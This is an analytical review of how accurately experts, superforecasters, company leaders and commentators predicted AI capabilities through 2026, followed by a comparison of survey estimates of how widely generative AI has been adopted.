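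They pointed out that ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters' 2024 results on different questions, and adjusts statistically for the difference. Many questions are about weather, sport and finance, where quick access to data helps a lot. Developers can also enter new systems every two weeks, so one might eventually pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, and the institute acknowledged in its post that people disagreed about the milestone's significance. Still, the complaint is fair. Someone can forecast when AI will reach a score without thinking the score is important, but calling the forecast "bullish" suggests that the forecaster thinks it is.

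### How the panel changed its mind in 2026

The panel's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute titled its report on the survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the panel had answered only one of the questions before, about the size of AI's impact by 2040. Panellists answered it using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

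Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose nearly twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. Individual changes were less uniform, with 15% of participants raising their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by as much.

The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. In this survey, AGI meant a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039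 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The experts' forecasts imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 40%). That conditional 50% is easy to mistake for the overall chance. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which would be in the late 2050s if the probability rises steadily between the experts' dates. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

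The superforecasters' median date was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Their median date for a model completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was also earlier, at 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had predicted slower progress than the experts on every AI benchmark.

The experts' forecasts for the time horizon are hard to reconcile with each other. They started from 1.5 hours and expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months, the same rate as the established trend. Reaching eight hours would then take another one and a quarter doublings, or about nine months at that rate. Yet the experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was at least three years after the end of 2026. They apparently expected the trend to hold until the end of 2026 and then slow to roughly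 a quarter of its speed or less.

Respondents underestimated progress even for 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to those of the experts and superforecasters. In October, Todd's forecast of six hours by the end of the year looked on track.

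### A survey that came closer

A third group of forecasters did much better on benchmarks. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, invited its readers to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Of the 421 participants, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half of the participants expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

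| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems, where human experts score 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

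The largest error was on Cybench, where participants expected a gain of 27 percentage points and the actual gain was 47. Epoch infers from their written reasons that many thought the tasks were hard without working out what past progress implied. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, since these could suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks.

The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect partly because of luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement had a median about 30% below the final result, and those who answered afterwards had one about 10% above it. Combining the two groups gave a median almost exactly equal to the result. The announcement clearly helped, since the later answers were much closer, but if the survey had ended a few weeks earlier,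 its median would have been much less accurate.

The short time frame probably helped too. Predicting a score one year ahead leaves less room for surprises than predicting two or five years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away because nobody can build up a record of accuracy by forecasting AGI itself.

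But time alone can't explain the difference from the expert panel. The panel first answered its FrontierMath question in the summer of 2025, when the best score was 19%, and most panellists expected less than 32% by the end of 2026. The AI Digest group started from a similar score, after o3, but expected 40% by the end of 2025. Its members had less distinguished careers than the panel's professors and economists, but they followed AI closely enough to read a newsletter about it and may have paid more attention to the latest results.

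A general belief that AI would advance quickly does not seem to have made the forecasters accurate. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored slightly worse on the benchmark questions than those who expected them later, although the difference could be chance. Effort may have mattered more. Steinhardt noticed that AI experts had badly underestimated progress in casual conversation, but did well a year later when they made formal forecasts with small rewards for accuracy.

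### Were their ranges wide enough?

Someone who gives a good median may still be far too sure of it. An 80% interval should contain the result about 80% of the time, but the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini has found that people's intervals for AI questions tend to be too narrow.

The 2022 tournament shows that a small difference at the edge of a forecast range can matter. Steinhardt and the AI experts had almost the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, about 80%. The experts gave a 5% chance that the score would exceed 95%, whereas Steinhardt gave the same chance that it would exceed 97.5%. By August 2023, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed 95% and a 7% chance that it would exceed 97.5%. Steinhardt attributes his wider range to practice, since beginners usually underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be.

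The AI Digest survey is a partial exception to Carlini's finding. Participants could add 80% intervals to their forecasts, and Epoch counted how many contained the result:

| Question | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% |
| RE-Bench | 87% |
| OSWorld | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 77% |
| Cybench | 70% |
| Public concern about technology | 73% |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 58% |

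Across the five benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the result, almost exactly the share that should have. The evidence is weaker than the total of 684 intervals suggests, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so one surprising model could have made most of the intervals on a benchmark wrong. Fewer than half of the participants gave usable intervals, and those who did may have been the more careful ones. The intervals for revenue, where participants had less data to work from, were much too narrow.

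### Do benchmark forecasts tell us about useful ability?

Benchmarks suit tournaments because they produce a definite number on a definite date. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that such well-defined questions don't reflect how messy real situations are. This warning applies to the AI Digest survey's best results. RE-Bench, for example, consists of machine-learning problems with clear goals and quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Participants correctly predicted that models would beat the human experts' score on RE-Bench, but beating that score doesn't show that AI could do those experts' jobs.

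The same people did less well on questions about AI's risks. They gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in several areas. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of those medians is

(0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.26

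which is no better than answering 50% every time. Three questions are very few, and participants had to predict a company's decisions as well as its models' abilities. But their largest error was about ability. Many doubted that a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wanted to create such a threat, and Epoch thinks GPT-5.2 probably could.

Participants also overestimated public attention. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%.

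## Were company leaders, sceptics and commentators more accurate?

Tournament forecasters give probabilities and lose points when they are wrong. Company leaders and commentators mostly make predictions in interviews and essays, where they risk only their reputations, and news reports often leave out their caveats. The table gives four of the best-known predictions. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI, Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI, and Geoffrey Hinton is a pioneer of neural networks.

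| Forecaster | Wording | Deadline | Situation at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025 | "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | AI wrote roughly half of Anthropic's finished code, and less at most other companies |
| Altman, January 2025 | In 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | December 2025 | Many programmers used agents, but few other office workers did |
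| Musk, April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | December 2025 | AI still failed at many things that people do easily |
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | The US had more radiologists than before, and still too few |

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts all four predictions as missed. It was published by AI Forecast Ledger, a small anonymous website that uses two AI models to check its verdicts. The site had settled five predictions by September 2026, and the only hit was the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four verdicts are reasonable, but each depends on how one reads the prediction, and a different reading of the code prediction would make it a hit.

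### Whose code, and by when?

At a public meeting on 10 March 2025, Amodei hedged the second half of his prediction, saying that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and judge whether a design was secure. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that AI would write 90% of "all the code produced", and a photo caption had him saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

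He never said whose code he meant. About seven months later, Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), which charitably assumed that he meant Anthropic's code. Redwood's estimates, given below, rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. The figure for other companies comes from Fortune (2026), and the last two figures come from Anthropic's statements in autumn 2026.

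| What to count | When | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Code at most other businesses | January 2026 | 20–40% |
| Code that Anthropic merged into its shared software | October 2025 | about 50% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone runs once | October 2025 | closer to 90% than 50% |
| Code contributions at Anthropic | September 2026 | over 90% |
| AI research and development work at Anthropic that Claude led | August 2026 | 26% |

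The prediction was badly wrong for the software industry as a whole. For finished code at Anthropic, it was wrong in September 2025 but right a year later. Someone could argue that it came true nearly on time by counting throwaway scripts, but few people would think of those as the code a company writes.

Redwood Research suggests reading "three to six months" as about a 65% chance within six months. If only merged code at Anthropic counts, the prediction failed, and that reading gives it a Brier score of 0.65² = 0.42. This is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%, but much better than the 0.95 superforecasters got for their forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad.

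The share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. An engineer who used to write 100 useful lines a day could add 900 AI-written lines that nobody much needs. AI would then be writing 90% of the code, but the engineer would get little more done. Redwood Research guessed that even a true 90% would make Anthropic's engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic's estimate of the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. That measure is closer to what people worry about when they hear "90%", although it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

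Amodei's later statements were less careful than the original prediction. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He then told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked him to confirm this, he said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood Research was more concerned by these later statements than by the missed date. When The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction after six months, it gave an F.

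Amodei's larger forecast is still open. At the same meeting, he said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years, models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. The deadline therefore falls between March 2027 and March 2029. Anthropic has predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%.

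### Agents, genius and radiologists

Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that agents "may" join the workforce and "materially change the output of companies". "May" makes the prediction almost impossible to disprove, and "materially" has no threshold. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's product chief, said more specifically that ChatGPT would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms in 2025.

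Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, concluded that none of the predicted changes had happened. Agents were already good at programming, but OpenAI's general-purpose agent once spent 14 minutes trying unsuccessfully to select an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. The investment firm Radical Ventures (2025), which had predicted that web agents would become mainstream that year, graded its forecast "Wrong". Altman was therefore arguably right about programming but wrong about most other office work.

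Newport also wrote that nobody knew how to build the digital employees that companies had promised, and he quoted Gary Marcus, who thought that language models would never be capable of it. Nine months later, thousands of OpenAI's agents worked together for days and solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That is evidence that the technology can handle long tasks, but solving a maths problem isn't an office job, and in Hong's November 2026 tests no model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. Newport was right about 2025, but his broader claim has held up badly, and Marcus's prediction looks much less likely to be right than it did.

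Musk gave two different deadlines in the same interview. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quotes the version in the table. BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes him as saying that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years", which allows until April 2026. Neither deadline was met. In January 2026, NDTV (2026) reported that he now thought it might happen by the end of 2026 and "no later than next year", so his expected date had moved back by a year in 21 months.

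"Smarter" is also becoming harder to judge. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, but METR's staff found no use for any of the AI evaluations that models designed for them. A person who could prove those theorems could almost certainly design a useful evaluation. Without a definition of "smarter", Musk and a critic could disagree about whether his latest forecast was correct or absurd.

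Hinton predicted that software would be better than radiologists at reading scans by 2021, and advised that we stop training radiologists. The advice was bad, because the number of radiologists in the US rose 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there was still a shortage. But headcount can't show whether his prediction about software was right. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on a conservative news site, reports that Hinton has admitted his prediction about jobs was wrong.

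### AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a much more detailed forecast than any of these. It describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team included Eli Lifland, a highly ranked superforecaster, and was led by Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 essay had been so accurate about the technology that OpenAI hired him a year later.

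In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. If the scenario has something happening after six months and it takes twelve, the pace is 0.5. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts the overall pace at about 0.65. That figure can be turned into new dates. In the scenario, the rapid acceleration starts about 21 months after publication and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the speed, those times become

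21 / 0.65 = 32 months, and 33 / 0.65 = 51 months

which means from December 2027 to July 2029. The team expects growth in computing power to slow, which would move the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario's individual predictions varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted, while its revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace in the team's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Growth was 1.04 times the pace in a corrected version.

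The overall figure also depends on how the team averaged its results. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. The team averaged within each category first so that this topic would not dominate. That choice gave its forecast a lower score, which eases some of the suspicion that comes with grading one's own work.

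The story came close to what happened in predicting that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change how programmers worked. It overestimated the gap between the leading American companies, which was at most about two months rather than three to nine. One reader objected that even this comparison was too simple, because different companies were ahead in different areas.

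By October 2026, Todd reported that events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, making it one of the most accurate forecasts he compared. He points out that the scenario described the course of events its writers considered most likely (the mode), not their median forecast. Because they allowed for very long delays, their median dates were later than the mode, so they expected reality to be somewhat slower than the story. The scenario's most dramatic claims are still untested because they concern 2027.

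### Was progress stalling?

Some commentators made the opposite prediction, that AI progress was slowing. The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 seemed to support them. On 8 August, in a comment that Willison recorded, Altman admitted that the launch had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for". A month later, Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to adopt their own cautious view of AI's effects.

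Even before the 2026 results, METR's measurements showed no slowdown. The 50% time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time, more than doubled in the six months before GPT-5 and doubled again by November, though these estimates have wide margins of error. People had reacted to a troubled product launch and to a model that was only moderately better than others released that year. GPT-5 could still handle tasks about 27 times as long as GPT-4 could.

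Sceptics and enthusiasts both made predictions that are hard to grade. In the collection *2025 in AI predictions*, the AI researcher François Chollet responds to talk of the AI bubble bursting in 2026 by saying "what cannot go on forever eventually stops". That prediction has no date, so it can never be shown to be false. The programmer Victor Taelin wrote that AGI was coming in 2026, "more likely than not", but he did not define AGI, so his prediction will be hard to settle even in January 2027.

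A sceptical forecast is more useful when it names an obstacle that someone can check. Newport's example of a drop-down menu showed an obstacle for the agents of 2025, and anyone can test a newer agent on the same website. Marcus's dismissal of Eric Schmidt's forecast about mathematics could also be checked, and it turned out to be wrong.

### Did company leaders come closest?

In October 2026 Todd compared groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His suggested rule is that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will probably happen in six to 18 months.

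Todd chose the questions, and most of them came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, so he was scoring his fellow panellists alongside himself. He also had a position to defend, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he reports his mistakes plainly. Three of his panel forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two were much too low.

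The AI Digest survey that Epoch AI reviewed asked different questions, and its median forecast was too low on some benchmarks but close or too high on others. This is consistent with Todd's findings about the panel, but it shows that the claim in his title, "almost everyone underestimated it", is too broad.

The 2022 tournament is independent evidence for ranking superforecasters below experts on AI. But that ranking may already be out of date, because by spring 2026 the panel's superforecasters no longer expected AGI later than its experts did.

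The evidence about company leaders is weaker. Panellists answered fixed questions with numbers, whereas leaders chose what to talk about and when, and usually left themselves room to reinterpret it. Todd's rule can be tested on the predictions in the first table by allowing each one up to three times as long as its forecaster did:

- Amodei's six months become 18, which takes the deadline to September 2026. That is just late enough to make him right about Anthropic, though not about software in general.
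- Altman's year becomes three, so his prediction stays open until the end of 2027.
- Musk's 21 months become 63, which gives him until the middle of 2029.

The rule works fairly well for claims about the next six months, which is what Todd proposed it for. For longer forecasts, it allows so much extra time that almost nothing could count against a leader for years. It also works only for forecasts about what a model can do, or about its use inside the company that makes it. Hinton, who made the oldest prediction in the table, had no product to sell, and tripling his five years would still not make "stop training radiologists" good advice in 2016.

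### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that predictions about AI's effects often fail because a long causal chain separates a more capable model from a change in society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI rather than when a company develops it, so individuals, organisations and governments have many chances to influence the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many of the limits on what AI can do in the world lie outside the system, so a more capable model can't remove them by redesigning itself.

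In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor do not use "normal" to mean weak or unimportant. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they never predicted that progress would stall. AI solving a Millennium Prize problem is therefore not in itself evidence against their thesis. They also consider social effects harder to predict than capabilities. For example, few people foresaw how common AI companions would become, while the widely expected wave of AI election manipulation had not arrived by September 2025.

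The record has mostly supported them on diffusion. Todd, who thinks AI moved much faster than people expected, agrees that it had not had large effects on GDP or employment by October 2026. In January 2026, AI wrote only 20 to 40% of the code at most companies other than Anthropic, even though they could buy nearly the same models that Anthropic used. The restrictions on Mythos and Fable in 2026 show that companies and governments can intervene when models are deployed.

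The thesis is less convincing where there are few steps between a new capability and its effects. OpenAI published a proof about a week after starting work on the Millennium problems, and no hospital, school or employer had to change how it worked. AI research is a more important case, because the company that develops the model is also its first user. If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, as METR's study suggests it might have, gains in capability are already producing further gains, whether or not the rest of the economy has adapted.

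Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this objection, and say their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself. It may well hold for employment or medicine. But they also conclude that people need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development", which is harder to defend when progress speeds up, because everyone who has to respond to new capabilities then has less time to do so.

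Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, and describe it as a very weak claim about cause and effect. That makes it useful for spotting bad forecasts, such as Hinton's inference that AI's ability to read scans would end radiology as a profession. It also makes the thesis hard to score, since they don't tie it to a particular impact by a particular date. Their clearest disagreement with AI 2027 is over a "fast takeoff", a sudden acceleration that would leave society little time to adapt. They reject the idea, and nothing up to late 2026 has settled the question.

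### Commentators who grade themselves

Since 2018, the annual State of AI Report has ended with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. A year later its writers mark each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, publish the reason, and leave the original wording unchanged. By autumn 2026 they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partials count as half:

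(33 + 13/2) / 69 = 57%

Their latest predictions had the lowest share of full hits, with two out of ten, plus five partial hits and three misses. Ten predictions are too few to show that AI has become harder to forecast. Even for the full set of 69, chance alone could move the 48% by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

The writers predicted technology more accurately than geopolitics or investment. In the reports up to 2024, counting partly correct predictions as half, they scored 75% on what companies would build and use, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment. Many of the predictions they missed came true later than they expected. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022.

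State of AI Report has got some difficult predictions right. In 2024 it predicted that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning benchmarks, and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did so within three months. Other grades it has given its own predictions look generous. *The Calls We Got Right* includes its prediction that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI alignment organisations". The evidence it gives is a $450 million investment in Anthropic, which does alignment research but was also building some of the most powerful models.

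Because the writers give no probabilities, readers can't tell whether 48% is a good score. If they thought each prediction had an even chance, their confidence was almost exactly right, but if they were 90% sure, they were far too confident. They fairly point out that they choose unusual events because predicting that little will change would be easy and uninformative. Readers can still learn far more from this record than from commentators who never check their past predictions.

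### How much should a commercial motive count?

AI companies need investors and customers, and both are easier to find if people expect rapid progress. Musk was seeking billions of dollars for xAI when he made his 2024 prediction. Morris notes that Musk's forecasts about products he is trying to sell are often premature, and cites his promises about self-driving Teslas. Redwood Research says that Amodei has an incentive to make progress look fast and his earlier predictions look correct.

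A motive like this is a reason to give a forecast less weight, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI will reach some milestone within a year, and a chief executive announces that it will. If executives would say so 90% of the time when the milestone is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, the announcement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and your estimate should rise to about 27%. It should stay at 20% if they would say so equally often in both cases, and fall only if they are more likely to say so when the milestone isn't coming.

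Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an earlier review by Todd, says they have the best view of the next generation of models, though it criticises their unclear definitions. People who dismissed everything they said as marketing would have predicted capabilities badly in 2025 and 2026, when forecasters with no financial interest made larger errors in the other direction. Sceptics can have a financial interest too. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, are turning their essay into a book, but that is not a good basis for judging its argument.

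The form of a claim is often a better guide to its accuracy than the speaker's motive. Redwood Research trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, more than Amodei's remarks in interviews, because Anthropic has more ways to catch false statements before publishing them. Redwood also wants company leaders to make more predictions about specific AI abilities three to twelve months ahead, with criteria that outsiders can check.

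## How fast has generative AI been adopted, and did people judge that speed correctly?

About half of US adults used AI chatbots in February 2026, and about a quarter used one every day, according to Gottfried and colleagues. In an Edison Research poll three months later, published as SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026), 65% said they had used an AI platform in the past week. The two polls probably measured different things, since otherwise about 15% of American adults would have taken up chatbots in three months. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, a quarterly series by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, shows a rise of only four percentage points over roughly the same period.

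The two polls probably counted different things. Edison's list of platforms included Gemini and Meta AI, which people can come across in Google and Meta products without setting out to use a chatbot. Pew asked separately about chatbots and the AI summaries above search results. Six in ten adults said they read those summaries, more than said they used a chatbot.

Figures for work and business are even further apart. In spring 2026, Gallup found that half of US workers used AI at work, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. The previous October, a Federal Reserve survey had found that only one in four used generative AI on the job, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Census Bureau data put the share of businesses using AI at about a quarter, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) compares that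 kind of figure with payment records from the finance company Ramp and a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and reported that 69% of firms used AI.

| Who measured it | When | What they asked or counted | US result |
|---|---|---|---|
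| Pew, in Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Whether and how often adults use AI chatbots | about half; about a quarter daily |
| Edison Research, in SSRS | May 2026 | Which AI platforms adults used in the past week | 65% used at least one |
| Bick and colleagues | spring 2026 | Whether people aged 18–64 use generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 62% |
| Gallup, in Tech Newsday | spring 2026 | Whether and how often employees use AI at work | 50%; 13% daily |
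| Federal Reserve, in The Washington Times | October 2025 | Whether workers used generative AI on the job | 25% |
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | September–October 2026 | Whether a business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks | 24.6% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | Whether a business in Ramp's records paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | November 2025 | Which of several AI technologies an executive's firm uses | 78% |

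Question wording can't fully explain why survey estimates differ. In November 2025, a month after the Federal Reserve's survey, Bick and colleagues found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Their respondents belong to a commercial online panel, whose members may be keener on technology than most people. However, they weight the answers to match the population and got similar results from a second online panel. Surveys also disagree about the trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that Gallup and Bick's group found use at work rising towards 50%, while another research team found it falling.

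### Counting firms or counting workers

Most American firms are tiny, but large firms employ most American workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, gives this as the main reason estimates of business adoption differ. The table combines Allen's figures for firm size with averages that Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* from the Census Bureau's October 2026 data. The figure for the smallest firms is the mean of the figures for four narrower groups.

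| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Share of these firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

Weighting the last column by the share of firms gives the proportion of firms that use AI:

0.95 × 22.6 + 0.026 × 27.9 + 0.015 × 33.5 + 0.009 × 40.7 = 23%

Weighting it by the share of jobs gives the proportion of employees whose firm uses AI:

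0.266 × 22.6 + 0.076 × 27.9 + 0.097 × 33.5 + 0.562 × 40.7 = 34%

Yotzov and colleagues describe their 78% as a share of US firms, but Allen explains that it is weighted by employment, as the 34% is. Weighting therefore accounts for only about 11 percentage points of the 55-point gap between the Census figure and theirs.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the surveys ask about AI. Yotzov's group gave executives a list that included robotics and machine learning for data processing, and counted a firm as using AI if it ticked any item. Allen puts the figure for language models alone at 54%. The Census Bureau asks a single general question, which some businesses may take to mean substantial use, and about one in ten respondents say they don't know.

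Estimates of business adoption depend heavily on how the question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau switched from asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to asking whether it used AI "in any of its business functions". Measured adoption rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The old question missed firms that used AI only in functions such as marketing or administration. In the European Union, only about 21% of firms that use AI use it in production.

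Several early papers cited the old, low numbers as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo published a chart of the same data titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies". Adoption among firms with 250 or more employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, adoption among these firms then rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Apollo described a small dip accurately, but anyone who took it for the start of a decline was wrong.

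The series changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking firms whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements may hesitate to call that superintelligence, so a fall in the next figures would be weak evidence that firms had stopped using AI.

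Adoption figures can also mislead because of who was sampled. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says in its summary that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp's customers, who may not be representative of American businesses, and the Census Bureau found less than half that rate a few weeks later. Ramp's figure also measures payment rather than use, so it leaves out free tools and counts unused subscriptions. McKinsey's figure of nine in ten comes from 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of whom work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

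The best estimate is that about a quarter of American businesses use AI. The share of workers whose employers use it is considerably higher.

These percentages don't measure how much people use AI. The executives in Yotzov's survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) also found widespread but limited use among nearly 14,000 US workers. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five used AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks were done with AI by at least half of the people who perform them.

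### Was it faster than the personal computer?

In 1984 the US government's Current Population Survey began asking people whether they used a computer at work or at home. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, used the same wording to ask about generative AI. They counted the years from each technology's first mass-market product, the IBM PC in 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022. The figure for the internet comes from the Harvard Gazette (2024), and those for May 2026 from Equitable Growth.

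| Technology | Time since launch | Adults using it | Workers using it for their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 2 years | 20% | – |
| Personal computer | 3 years | 20% | 25% |
| Generative AI | nearly 2 years | 45% | 33% |
| Generative AI | 3½ years | 62% | 45% |

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* first reported that 39% of adults used generative AI in late 2024, and concluded that it had spread about as fast as the personal computer at work and faster outside work. The 2026 journal version raised the figure to 45% and concluded that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer at work too. The six-point increase equals more than half a year's growth at the recent rate of about ten points a year.

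The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* reports that the speed of adoption surprised even the economists who measured it. The finding that adoption was fast looks solid for the number of users, since it would hold even if the estimate were off by ten percentage points or more. Its implications for the technology are less clear.

Price is one reason to be cautious when comparing AI's adoption with that of computers and the internet. A computer was expensive in 1984, and the internet required a modem and a contract with a service provider. ChatGPT was free from the start and ran in a browser, so people needed hardly any skill and no new equipment. Homes and offices had already acquired computers and internet connections over the previous decades. Comparing the number of users therefore shows that AI was much easier to try, but not that people valued it more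 than early buyers valued their computers.

"Using" also means something different in each case, since buying a home computer in the early 1980s was a serious commitment, while asking a chatbot one question is enough to make someone a user. Among people who used generative AI for work in 2024, Bick and colleagues found that about a third used it every working day, and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes on it on the days they used it.

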